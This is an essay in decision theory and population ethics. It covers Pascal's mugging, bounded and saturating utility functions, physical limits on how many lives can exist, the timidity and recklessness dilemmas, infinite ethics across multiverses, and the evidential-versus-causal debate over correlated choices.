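Anyone certain that at most 10^122 lives can ever exist knows that neither stranger can do what he says. But an agent that values every life equally will still act on some probabilities that most people would ignore. A 10^−100 chance of 10^122 lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, so the agent prefers that chance to saving one life for certain, or even all eight billion people now alive. This preference is consistent, because the contradictions required infinitely many outcomes, which the limit rules out.

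The two limits also affect how complex the mugger's story must be before the agent can dismiss it. Suppose probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe a story. If the maximum is 10^122 lives, one life for certain is worth more than the mugger's offer once his story takes more than about 405 bits. If the maximum is 2^(10^122) lives, the story would need more than 10^122 bits, which is more than the reachable universe can store.

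Some versions of the mugging use much smaller numbers. In *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are strictly finite and, by Yudkowsky's account, offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument involves no magic and rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. A limit of 10^122 lives does not defeat either argument.

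Yudkowsky thinks numbers of this size should not cause the problem he had in mind. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he says he would give a random person's claim to run the universe a probability below 1 in 10^18, which is low enough to justify refusing Bostrom's mugger. He also expects people who live before a vast future to find plenty of ordinary ways to affect it, so they needn't pursue tiny chances.

A limit makes this reply stronger because a mugger can no longer beat every other use of the money by promising more. Nobody can promise more than the maximum, so the agent should look for the largest probability of reaching it. If spending five dollars on preventing human extinction had a 10^−15 chance of securing all 10^122 lives, it would be 10^85 times better than giving the money to a mugger for a 10^−100 chance of the same thing. The agent would refuse the mugger, but it would still give up a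 life it could save for certain to take the 10^−15 chance.

### Where the limit comes from

Another agent might have the saturating utility function *x*/(*x* + *K*), where *x* is the number of happy lives and *K* is 10^10. The function reaches half its maximum at ten billion lives. In an otherwise empty world, one certain happy life has a utility of about 10^−10. A 10^−100 chance of the best possible future has an expected utility of at most 10^−100. The certain life is therefore better by a factor of about 10^90, however many lives that future contains.

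| Utility function | Lives for certain that are as good as the St. Petersburg gamble | Chance of the maximum that is as good as one life for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Each life counts equally, no limit | no number is enough | none is small enough |
| Each life counts equally, up to 2^(10^122) | about 10^122 | 1 in 2^(10^122) |
| Each life counts equally, up to 10^122 | about 406 | 1 in 10^122 |
| *x*/(*x* + 10^10) | about 33 | about 1 in 10^10 |

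If eight billion people already exist, the last figure becomes about 1 in 18 billion. The saturating agent still accepts gambles that are very unlikely to succeed, but none as unlikely as the mugger's.

The finite-universe argument doesn't support the last row. The Bekenstein bound limits how many lives there can be, but it doesn't imply that the ten-billionth life is worth less than the first. If physicists discovered that the reachable universe could hold a thousand times as many lives as they had thought, an agent that counts lives equally would accept a chance of filling it a thousand times smaller than before. The saturating agent would hardly change its choices, because its limit comes from what it cares about.

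Physics can matter a great deal, though, to someone whose values already show diminishing returns. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm has no upper limit, so in an infinite universe a large enough prize would justify any odds. But going from eight billion lives to a maximum of 10^122 takes only about 372 doublings. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives would therefore give up one additional life only for a chance of the maximum better than about 1 in 2 trillion. If the maximum were 2^(10^122) lives, it would accept a chance of about 1 in 10^132.

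### Reasons to think that value saturates

Anyone who wants the protection of the saturating function has to justify it by appealing to what people value. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* appeals to introspection, since imagined utopias seem to approach an optimum. One commenter finds this the essay's most persuasive point, because a bound needs a justification beyond avoiding paradoxes, but wonders whether the feeling merely reflects how quickly people get used to good things.

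Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) argues from the value of variety. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it, and he developed the idea with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same vast population. In one, everybody has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In the other, everybody lives an exact copy of the best of those lives. The world of copies contains more welfare, but MacAskill thinks the varied one is better. He points out that most of us, if offered an extremely long life, would not choose to repeat one perfect experience forever, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored.

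On his view, possible types of experience form a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience lights up its own place and the places nearby. Each further experience of a similar type adds less light, and every place has a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similarly calculated total for bad ones.

The essay illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. Each type spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the squares that touch it, except for one type reserved for barely noticeable experiences. A square with *x* units of positive welfare adds *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world. Suppose a world has 18 units of welfare, all of one type, in the middle of the top row. Six squares get 3 units each, for a total value of 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and extra copies can never raise it above 6. If half the welfare instead belongs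 to the type in the middle of the bottom row, the middle row gets 3 units per square and the other rows get 1.5, for a total value of 5.85. The value of a sufficiently varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

Because value has a maximum on this view, a gamble at long enough odds is not worth taking, however large the prize. MacAskill also gives a reason to stop accepting tenfold increases in welfare. At some point, the only way to get ten times as much is to add near-copies of experiences that are already abundant.

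The view rejects fewer long shots if saturation sets in later, and MacAskill wants it to set in late so that the view agrees with total utilitarianism in normal situations. He suggests that a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one type. Taken literally, these figures make the best possible world worth something like 10^60 good experiences. If a life contains a few billion experiences, the view would reject a 10^−100 chance of that world in exchange for one life, but it would accept a 10^−40 chance. This is the commenter's dilemma again, because a limit high enough to preserve ordinary moral judgments also permits some very strange gambles.

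A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why there should be a ceiling at all, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. MacAskill answers that there is only so much valuable terrain to light up. But he has to assume this in his mathematics, either by making the landscape finite or by making the maximum brightness fall off quickly enough across it. He says one could defend the assumption on independent grounds or because it leads to an attractive theory. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that if theorists draw the map and fit the measurements to their own intuitions, the calculation will give them the results they want. This objection seems right about the ceiling, because the preference for variety is a good reason to think copies add less and less value, but it doesn't show that the total value of all possible variety is finite.

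Suffering is a harder problem for the view. If the badness of suffering has no limit, an agent will accept enormous suffering for certain to avoid a minute chance of even more. If it has a limit, further suffering hardly matters once there is enough of it. MacAskill imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. They can do nothing or choose an option that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. Under a theory with a lower bound, they should choose that option if the existing suffering is great enough. Suppose the function *x*/(*x* + 10^10) applies to suffering too, and 10^30 people already suffer. Another trillion lives of suffering then lower utility by only about 10^−38, while one good life in an empty universe raises it by about 10^−10. MacAskill calls the handling of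 very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks every alternative has implications about as bad.

### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Yudkowsky objects to changing one's values to escape a paradox. He wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without an upper bound. For example, he said there was no number of years *N* for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living *N* years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years.

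A commenter pointed out that a bounded function fits this preference. For example, a googolplex years could be worth 99, longer finite lives could approach 100, and living forever could be worth 101. The first option is then worth at most 80.0001 and the second about 80.8. Benja Fallenstein fixed the example by replacing eternal life with a longer finite one. The revised preference does require an unbounded function, but it also means giving up an 80% chance of an enormously long life for a near-zero chance of a longer one.

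Yudkowsky suspected that he would agree to this on reflection, because refusing would probably make his preferences inconsistent. The commenter then offered to bet one dollar against all of Yudkowsky's assets and future earnings, with Yudkowsky winning if the universe allows infinite computation. If extra life has unlimited value, Yudkowsky should accept, because the dollar would slightly improve his prospects in the universe where he has the most to gain. He declined, partly because he doesn't trust human reasoning, including his own, about tiny probabilities of huge payoffs.

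His principle is a good reply to anyone who adopts a bound only because it makes the mathematics easier, but it also protects people whose values do level off. The finite-universe argument doesn't violate the principle, because it restricts the possible outcomes, not the agent's values. For the same reason, the argument can't make an agent lose interest in long shots.

People whose values do level off face another problem as they approach the maximum. For an agent with *K* = 10^10, a world of 10^15 happy lives already has 99.999% of all possible value, so the agent would refuse to take a 1 in 50,000 risk of losing everything, even if success meant 10^122 lives. It would still want more lives if they came without risk, but only slightly. The commenter who posed the dilemma about high and low bounds calls this "utility death", meaning that one has become too jaded to care about anything new.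 He suspects that if people could solve the problem of death, they could solve this one too.

### Timidity and recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid both long shots and this kind of indifference. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky describe a similar chain of attractive steps, based on an argument by Wei Dai, that leads to almost certain death.

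Someone who takes every trade is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because they will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. Someone who stops is timid, because at some point they refuse a tiny extra risk however much it would increase the payoff. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive. An agent who maximises expected utility can be timid only if its utility function is bounded, and reckless only if it is unbounded. If *x* counts years instead of lives, the agent with the function *x*/(*x* + 10^10) stops after thirteen trades, with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years. It refuses the next trade, for a hundred trillion years, because the chance is 0.1% lower.

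Beckstead and Thomas think timidity looks worse in other cases. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the maximum, a timid agent chooses the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

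An agent with a bounded utility function can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the official history is true, the world's value is already near the upper limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A timid agent may therefore choose an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if the official history is true. With *K* = 10^10 and 10^18 good lives in the official history, helping one person in a world whose past had no net value would count as much as helping 10^16 people in the world the historians describe.

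Recklessness causes problems even for people who reject expected utility theory. Given some modest assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas prove that a reckless agent must either rank some gamble above every one of its own outcomes, or reject the principle that if one gamble turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. The reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. A physical limit prevents all of these problems, because they arise only when there is always a larger payoff available.

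The limit also weakens the devil's argument. If nobody can live more than 10^122 years, he has to stop after 122 trades, when the ticket still has an 88.5% chance of working. He would have to cut the probability by about 85% per trade to bring an agent that values every year equally down to a 10^−100 chance in 122 trades. The agent would still accept, because each trade would raise the expected number of years by about half. But turning down an 85% cut is much easier to defend than turning down a 0.1% cut. With a maximum of 2^(10^122) years, the devil can return to 0.1% cuts and reach a 10^−100 chance in only about 230,000 trades.

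## The multiverse objection and the reply that we cannot reach other universes

The limit of 10^122 lives covers only the part of reality that anyone here could affect. If there are infinitely many other regions or universes, the lives in them may make that limit look irrelevant.

1. Reality may contain infinitely many universes or regions, with lives worth living in infinitely many of them.
2. A good life has value wherever it takes place.
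3. The value of reality is the sum of the values of its parts.
4. So the value at issue has no finite limit, and a utility function that stops at the physical limit of one region is inadequate.

Total utilitarians already accept the second and third premises, and Sandberg and Manheim don't deny the first. They allow that even our own universe may be infinitely large, and their limit applies only to what lies inside the event horizon.

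The third premise fails if universes have weights that add up to one, because the value of reality is then a weighted average. For example, if infinitely many universes are worth 5 units each and have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their weighted total is 5. Whether physics supplies such weights depends on the kind of multiverse.

### Four kinds of multiverse

The simplest kind is ordinary space that never ends. Astronomers find that space is flat, or very nearly, and flat space can go on forever. The theory of inflation, which says that the early universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second, also favours a vast universe. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, inflationary theories imply that our universe is infinite. Sandberg and Manheim are more cautious, noting that mainstream cosmology also allows a finite, closed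 universe. If space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball, current measurements imply that its volume is at least several hundred times that of the part we can see. No measurement could distinguish a large enough closed universe from an infinite flat one, so this question may stay open.

If space is infinite, we should expect near-copies of our surroundings. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin conclude that every history with a nonzero probability occurs in infinitely many regions, partly on the premise that the number of possible histories is finite. Sandberg and Manheim use much the same claim to show that value within one region is limited, so a premise of the finite-universe argument also supports the conclusion that an infinite universe contains copies. The Bekenstein bound allows the reachable universe about 10^(2.5×10^121)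 states. If they were all equally likely, someone would have to search roughly that many regions to find an exact duplicate of ours.

Endless space does not give its regions weights that add up to one. There is no reason to weight regions of the same size differently, and infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. Physicists can still measure what fraction of the regions inside a sphere are of a certain type, and see what value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. Across all types, these limiting fractions add up to one, so they define an average value per region. But someone who cares about the total has no obvious reason to switch to the average.

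Another kind of multiverse contains regions with different physical constants. In many versions of inflation, the rapid expansion never stops everywhere at once. It stops in separate bubbles, and each bubble becomes a universe that may have its own density of dark energy or its own particle masses. The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody has detected another bubble. In 1987, the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that if the density of dark energy varies between regions, observers should expect to find a small value that is probably not zero, because galaxies can't form where it is large. Astronomers found such a value in 1998.

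In an inflating multiverse, even the fractions are in dispute, a difficulty cosmologists call the measure problem. Fractions of an infinite set can depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even if we count them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are if we count them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, although every number still appears exactly once. In ordinary space, counting what lies inside a growing sphere gives a natural order. But in an inflating multiverse new bubbles form faster and faster, so most of the bubbles in any count are recent ones near its edge, and the fractions depend on how the edge is drawn.

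Quantum mechanics may add a multiverse of branches. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Supporters like it because it uses the standard equation of quantum mechanics without an extra rule to make one result real. Rival interpretations fit the same experiments, so the evidence doesn't favour it over them.

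Quantum branches do have weights that add up to one. If an atom has a 1/4 chance of decaying in the next hour, the branches in which it decays have a total weight of 1/4 and the others have 3/4. So if no branch can contain more than 10^122 lives, the weighted total can't exceed 10^122. But if the branches have no common limit, the weighted total can be infinite. A St. Petersburg gamble that used quantum coins would produce branches with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and prizes of 2 utils, 4 utils, 8 utils and so on. Each branch would add 1 util to the weighted total, so the total would be infinite.

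The largest multiverse is the one the cosmologist Max Tegmark proposed in 1998, in which every mathematical structure exists in the same way as our universe. The case for it is philosophical. Mathematics describes our universe remarkably well, and if all structures exist, nobody has to explain why our universe's equations were singled out. The proposal doesn't assign weights to the structures. Giving simpler ones more weight, as a universal prior does with programs, would be a further assumption.

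Of the four, only quantum branches have agreed weights that add up to one, and those weights don't help if space within each branch is infinite.

### What an infinite total does to a utility function

If the objection is right, it defeats ordinary unbounded utility functions along with the finite limit, even though it seems to show that an agent needs an unbounded function. An ordinary unbounded function gives every outcome a finite value, and that value cannot equal the number of lives in a world with infinitely many. An agent whose utility is the number of happy lives can rank populations of any finite size, including the enormous ones on Christiano's list, but its function is undefined for an infinite population.

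A bounded function does a little better. The function *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of lives, approaches 1 as *n* grows, so an agent can give an infinite population the value 1 and rank it above every finite population. But all worlds with infinitely many happy lives then get the same value, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in a 2011 paper on infinite ethics. If the universe contains infinitely many happy lives, saving one more leaves the total infinite, and so does killing eight billion people. An agent who wants to maximise the total then has no reason to prefer one option to another, which philosophers call infinitarian paralysis. If there are also infinitely many miserable lives, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that even vast effects on the far future would then not make the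 world morally better.

An agent can escape some of this paralysis if it thinks the universe might be finite. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) applies stochastic dominance, which compares gambles by their chances of reaching each level of value. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% chance to the world being infinitely good, a 39% chance to it being infinitely bad, and a 1% chance to it being finite. In the finite case, one option leaves 101 happy lives and the other leaves 100. Neither option has a defined expected value, but the first dominates because the infinite outcomes are equally likely under both options and its finite outcome is better.

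The verdict depends entirely on the 1% chance. If the person became certain that the universe was infinite and still measured value on a scale that ended in plus and minus infinity, the two options would be equally good. That seems wrong, since learning that the universe is larger shouldn't make saving a life pointless.

*Positive utility in an infinite universe*, a reply to Bostrom, traces the problem to the inference that worlds with equal total utility are equally good. It takes as an axiom that adding a good life makes a world better, whatever else the world contains. Under the opposing view, an agent is indifferent between creating someone with a wonderful life and someone with a terrible one, as long as the total remains infinite.

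That axiom conflicts with a natural idea of impartiality. Suppose each person in an endless row has one unit of welfare, and the first person's welfare is then reduced to zero. We can pair the second person with the original first, the third with the original second, and so on. Everybody in the original row then has a partner at the same level, and one person at zero is left over. If such a pairing showed that the two worlds were equally good, harming the first person would not have made the world worse. The essay responds that pairings are too crude to reveal the change, because an endless row can also be paired with half of itself or with two copies of itself.

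The conflict extends beyond this example. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another with the same people if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. *Evaluating the Infinite* reports Luc Lauwers's 1998 proof that no ranking can satisfy this principle and be unaffected by every infinite reshuffling of the values. The conflict does not arise when only finitely many values are reshuffled.

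With hyperreal numbers, a finite change can alter an infinite total. Suppose value fills endless space evenly, with ρ units in each unit of volume. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives the whole space a value of ρω³, where ω is an infinite number. One more happy life raises this to ρω³ + 1. The method still needs much development before it can handle a physically realistic universe, where matter is unevenly distributed and space has no preferred centre.

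### What a choice can change

Sandberg and Manheim reply that the value of a decision depends only on what the decision affects, and that this part of the universe is finite. Infinitely many lives may exist beyond the event horizon, but no choice made here changes them. Soares sets aside the unreachable regions on Christiano's list for the same reason.

The reply accepts that value may be infinite but denies that the stakes must therefore be infinite. To apply it, an agent has to add up differences in value instead of comparing totals. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes a way to do this, which is to take the difference between each person's welfare in one possible world and in another, and then add up these differences. The first world is at least as good as the second if the sum converges to zero or more, whatever the order of addition.

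For example, suppose infinitely many people have 10 units of welfare each. One option gives three of them 2 extra units each, and another gives one of them 5 extra units. Total welfare is infinite either way, but the first option adds 6 units and the second adds 5, so the first is better. Calculating the totals first and then subtracting would give infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The rule can also help people who care about average welfare, since changing finitely many lives can't move the average of an infinite population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* suggests that an average utilitarian who can affect only a finite part should value each added person by how far their welfare is above or below the background average. If the average is 6, adding someone at 7 counts as a gain of 1, and adding someone at 5 as a loss of 1. This requires a definite average, which depends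 on the frequencies that cosmologists find hard to define in an inflating multiverse.

An agent with the saturating function can't use this reply so easily. If the agent applies *n*/(*n* + 1) to every life in reality, and infinitely many happy lives already exist, saving another life doesn't raise its utility. Total utilitarians can subtract the background because they value each life equally, however many others exist. A saturating agent can ignore the background only if its function counts just the lives within its reach.

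Boltzmann brains, the minds that chance fluctuations would assemble after heat death, complicate the idea that everything we can affect is finite. Sandberg and Manheim first say that nobody can affect these brains or how they are distributed, but later say that our actions affect them unpredictably. The later claim is harder to defend because moving a chair today might then change which brains appear throughout an endless future, so the difference between two choices would involve infinitely many lives.

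Suppose each such change is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. After a million changes, the sum of the differences is typically about a thousand units above or below zero. After a trillion, it is typically about a million. The sum never converges, so adding up the actual differences gives no answer. But the expected value of each change is zero, so the expected total after any number of changes is also zero. The reply still works if the agent takes the expected value of each change first and then adds up those values.

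Sandberg and Manheim rely on a more general point about the problem of cluelessness, philosophers' long-standing worry that ordinary actions have enormous unforeseeable consequences. They think any solution to this problem would allow agents to disregard effects they cannot predict. This doesn't cover their exception, a decision that destroys space-time, because such a decision would predictably prevent all the later brains. Preventing them would be good if their experiences would be bad on balance, and bad if their experiences would be good.

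### Choices that near-copies share

The reply also assumes that a choice matters only through what it causes, and decision theorists disagree about this. Causal decision theory weighs each outcome by the probability that an act would cause it, while evidential decision theory uses the outcome's probability given that the agent performs the act. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, because an act that causes something is normally also evidence for it.

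*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, gives an example where evidential and causal decision theory disagree. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already filled the boxes.

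| | Ten doses in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 10 lives saved | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives saved | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the agent's choice cannot change their contents and taking box A always saves one more person. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only box B, which has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, which is 8.8 fewer.

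The same disagreement arises without a predictor if other people reason like the agent. Suppose a lifeguard sees someone struggling far from shore and is tempted to leave the rescue to a colleague. In endless space, infinitely many lifeguards with nearly the same brain face nearly the same choice. They can't signal to each other, but because they think alike, one lifeguard's decision to swim out is evidence that most of the others swim out too. Causal decision theory counts only the lifeguard's own rescue, but under evidential decision theory all the rescues count, so a single decision seems to settle infinitely many outcomes outside the event horizon.

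This reply also runs into Bostrom's problem. If every possible history happens somewhere, infinitely many lifeguards swim out and infinitely many stay on the beach, whatever this lifeguard does. MacAskill and colleagues notice the same difficulty in the example with the boxes. The number of lives saved is the same infinity whether infinitely many agents save ten lives each or one life each. An evidential agent who simply counts lives saved would therefore be indifferent between taking one box and taking both.

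To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues turn to a rule from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which compares the value in a region of space and time around the agent as that region grows without limit. One world is better than another if, beyond some size, the region always contains more value in the first world than in the second. Once the region contains a thousand agents, 10,000 lives are saved there in the world where they all take only box B, compared with 1,000 in the other. The gap keeps growing, so the world where they take only box B is better. Frank Arntzenius extended the rule to uncertain choices by using the expected value in each region.

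The rule makes a world's value depend on where people are, which many people will find hard to accept. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of +1 and infinitely many have −1. If the agent meets two happy people for every unhappy one while moving outwards, the total grows without limit. If the same people are rearranged so that the agent meets two unhappy people for every happy one, the total falls without limit. Under the rule, the first arrangement is better, although nobody is better or worse off in it, and the form of Pareto that MacAskill and colleagues use implies that the two are equally good. They cite work by Amanda Askell showing that Pareto, together with other plausible assumptions, makes many pairs of infinite worlds incomparable. They therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably have to count correlated choices.

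Some other agents might tend to do the opposite of what this agent does. If they were exactly as common as the near-copies, the effects would cancel, but MacAskill and colleagues consider an exact balance very unlikely. If agents who do the opposite were more common, evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, but the stakes under that theory would still be enormous.

Correlated choices may matter even between agents with different values. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which recommends cooperating with someone who reasons similarly enough. Suppose one civilisation wants art, another wants scientific discoveries, and neither can ever reach the other. Each can produce 3 units of what it wants, or 2 units of each good. If both produce only what they want, each gets 3 units.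 If both produce the mixture, each gets 4, half of them from the other civilisation. An agent that expects the two decisions to match should therefore choose the mixture. Work on this idea has continued since 2017, although according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, it is not among the organisation's current research priorities.

Someone who finds all this implausible may still be unable to ignore it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person who is unsure which decision theory is correct should hedge. In their example, an agent can take only an opaque box, which might contain a million doses of the cure, or take both that box and a transparent one containing a stick of gum. Taking both means losing a million lives if evidential decision theory is right about what matters, while taking only the opaque box means forgoing a stick of gum if causal decision theory is right. Even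 someone who strongly favours the causal theory therefore has a reason to take only the opaque box.

In the original example, an agent who gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being correct would take both boxes if no other agents were involved. The evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times higher for the agent to take only one. If the agent's choice made each other agent 1% more likely to choose the same way, 1,025 other agents would be enough. If the agent gave the theory a one-in-a-trillion chance, the agent would need about 114 billion near-copies whose choices always matched its own, and infinite space contains more than that.

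The calculation depends on measuring both theories' stakes on one scale, and a critic could object that this scale guarantees that the evidential theory wins. MacAskill and colleagues answer with an evil twin, who makes the same choice as the agent but gives the proceeds to a harmful cause. If the twin's sums are half as large, he cancels half of the evidential stakes and none of the causal ones, which leaves $4,800 at stake for the evidential theory and $10,000 for the causal theory. So either theory can have the higher stakes on this scale, although the causal theory rarely will when there are vast numbers of near-copies and few evil twins.

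Sandberg and Manheim accept that non-causal decision theories could make the stakes infinite in some cosmologies. Their example is Tegmark's multiverse, and they cite William Stoeger and colleagues' objection that its universes are unreachable and unfalsifiable. They point out that philosophers usually defend non-causal theories by showing that people who follow them get better results. They therefore call it "a bit perverse", though not inconsistent, to use such a theory to overturn the consequentialism that justified it.

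These answers are weaker than their reply about causal effects. Choices can be correlated even if not all mathematical structures exist, because endless space contains enough near-copies, and cosmologists can at least test the theories that predict endless space. A lifeguard who counts the other rescues can also remain a consequentialist. She still chooses the act that goes with the best expected consequences, and rejects only the claim that the act must cause them. Soares himself helped develop functional decision theory, a non-causal theory to which MacAskill and colleagues also apply their argument. He allows that his reply may not apply to regions whose inhabitants are thinking about us in particular.

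Physics limits what we can reach, but the claim that nothing beyond that limit should affect a choice comes from causal decision theory. According to MacAskill and colleagues, this theory has more supporters than evidential decision theory. A supporter who is certain of it can dismiss the near-copies, but one who is only confident has to explain why hedging between the two theories is a mistake.

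### A small chance of infinite influence

A convinced causal decision theorist may still give some probability to being able to cause infinite good. Physics might permit reversing entropy, for example, or creating new universes that never end. As in Pascal's wager, an infinite payoff multiplied by any probability *p* above zero gives an infinite expected value. Sandberg and Manheim concede that this would make every finite comparison pointless. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that improbable physical scenarios with infinite predictable effects create substantial unresolved problems for infinite ethics.

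The argument applies to too many options to guide anyone's choice. Almost every option, including staying in bed, has some minute chance of leading to infinite value. All of these options then have infinite expected value, so the agent again cannot choose between them.

Ranking infinite prospects by their probability lets an agent choose between them but gives finite goods almost no role. Suppose one project has a 2 in 10^30 chance of producing an endless happy civilisation. Another has a 1 in 10^30 chance of producing the same civilisation and also saves eight billion people for certain. Under this ranking, the agent should choose the first project, because the extra 1 in 10^30 chance of infinite value outweighs eight billion lives. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two, so the agent would sacrifice everyone alive for a difference it couldn't measure. If the projects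 might also produce endless misery, it wouldn't even know which one had the better infinite prospects.

Soares leaves infinite utility out of his everyday model. He says the term has no meaning there, so he can't assign it any probability, not even zero.

Standard decision theory gives Soares some support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out outcomes with infinite utility, so their theory doesn't allow multiplying *p* by ∞. But "infinitely many people are happy" has a clear meaning even if "infinite utility" doesn't. Anyone who would rather create an endless heaven than an endless hell has a preference between infinite outcomes, and we can ask them how small a chance of the heaven is worth taking. Soares's reply removes a bad way of representing such preferences, but the agent still needs some way to act on them.

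Sandberg and Manheim instead question whether an agent has to maximise expected value in such a case. They consider a choice between a certain $100 and a 60% chance of $200. Someone who gambles once has a 40% chance of getting nothing. Over a hundred such choices, always gambling brings in $12,000 on average instead of $10,000, with less than a 2% chance of ending up below $10,000. Traders in financial markets can also profit by taking risks and hedging them. But the question of which physical laws are true has only one answer, so the bet can't be repeated, and nobody can hedge against it.

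This is a good reason to refuse long shots if value means money or lives. It works less well against expected utility theory, where an agent's utility function already includes its attitude to risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to single choices and don't appeal to repetition. An agent that accepts those axioms can refuse every sufficiently small chance of a good outcome, no matter how good the outcome is, only if its utility function is bounded. Sandberg and Manheim set out to show that the bound comes from physics, but in this reply it comes from the agent's caution.

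They also consider an agent that tries to minimise regret, and so would have infinite regret about missing an infinite payoff. They answer that the usual arguments for minimising regret either depend on the long run, like those for risk neutrality, or come from games against opponents. They mention Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt's moral parliament for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. In it, representatives of each theory bargain over what to do, which prevents a theory that assigns infinite stakes from controlling every decision. This doesn't help someone who is certain of total utilitarianism and unsure about physics, because only one theory is then represented.

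An agent whose values make its utility level off can handle the small chance directly. Suppose the agent with the function *x*/(*x* + 10^10), where *x* is the number of happy lives, gives an endless happy civilisation the maximum value of 1. A 2 in 10^30 chance of that civilisation is then worth 2×10^−30, far less than the roughly 10^−10 the agent gains by saving one life in an otherwise empty world. But if *x* includes everyone in an endless universe that already contains infinitely many happy people, the agent's utility is 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to save anyone.

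## Whether a utility function ranks single universes or the whole multiverse

An agent whose saturating utility function counts everyone in an endless universe has no reason to save anyone. If the function counted only the people in one universe or one region, the agent would have plenty of reason to save people. Expected utility theory doesn't settle whom to count, because its axioms apply to any set of outcomes that an agent can rank. Participants in the dispute have interpreted the function in three ways.

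- The function ranks rival candidates for the whole of reality. Only one candidate is actual, and a multiverse is a single candidate.
- All the universes exist. The agent gives each one a utility, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results.
- Everything possible exists. Reality then has one total value, and the agent has nothing to choose between.

### Two universes and two options

Suppose there are two universes, and an agent's utility function is U(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is an amount of welfare. Option A produces 1 unit in each universe. Option B produces 3 units in one and nothing in the other.

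If only one of the universes is real, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the real one, option A has an expected utility of U(1) = 0.5. Option B gives an even chance of U(3) = 0.75 or U(0) = 0, so its expected utility is 0.375 and A is better. If both universes exist and the agent applies U to their combined welfare, A has a utility of U(2) = 0.67 and B has a utility of U(3) = 0.75, so B is better. If both exist but the agent applies U to each separately and gives each a weight of 1/2, A is again better, by 0.5 to 0.375.

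| What exists, and how the agent uses U | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe, at even odds | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |
| Both, with U applied to the total | 0.67 | 0.75 | B |
| Both, with U applied to each and weights of 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |
| Both, with U applied to the average | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Everything possible, with U applied to the total | 0.83 | 0.83 | neither |

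The last row assumes that another agent somewhere faces the same choice and takes the other option. Reality then contains 2 units from A and 3 from B, regardless of which agent chose which option.

A function that simply counts welfare favours B in every row except the last, so a total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare doesn't have to decide between the first two readings. Anyone who defends a bounded function does have to decide, because such a function flattens out and so penalises unevenness between the things the agent applies it to.

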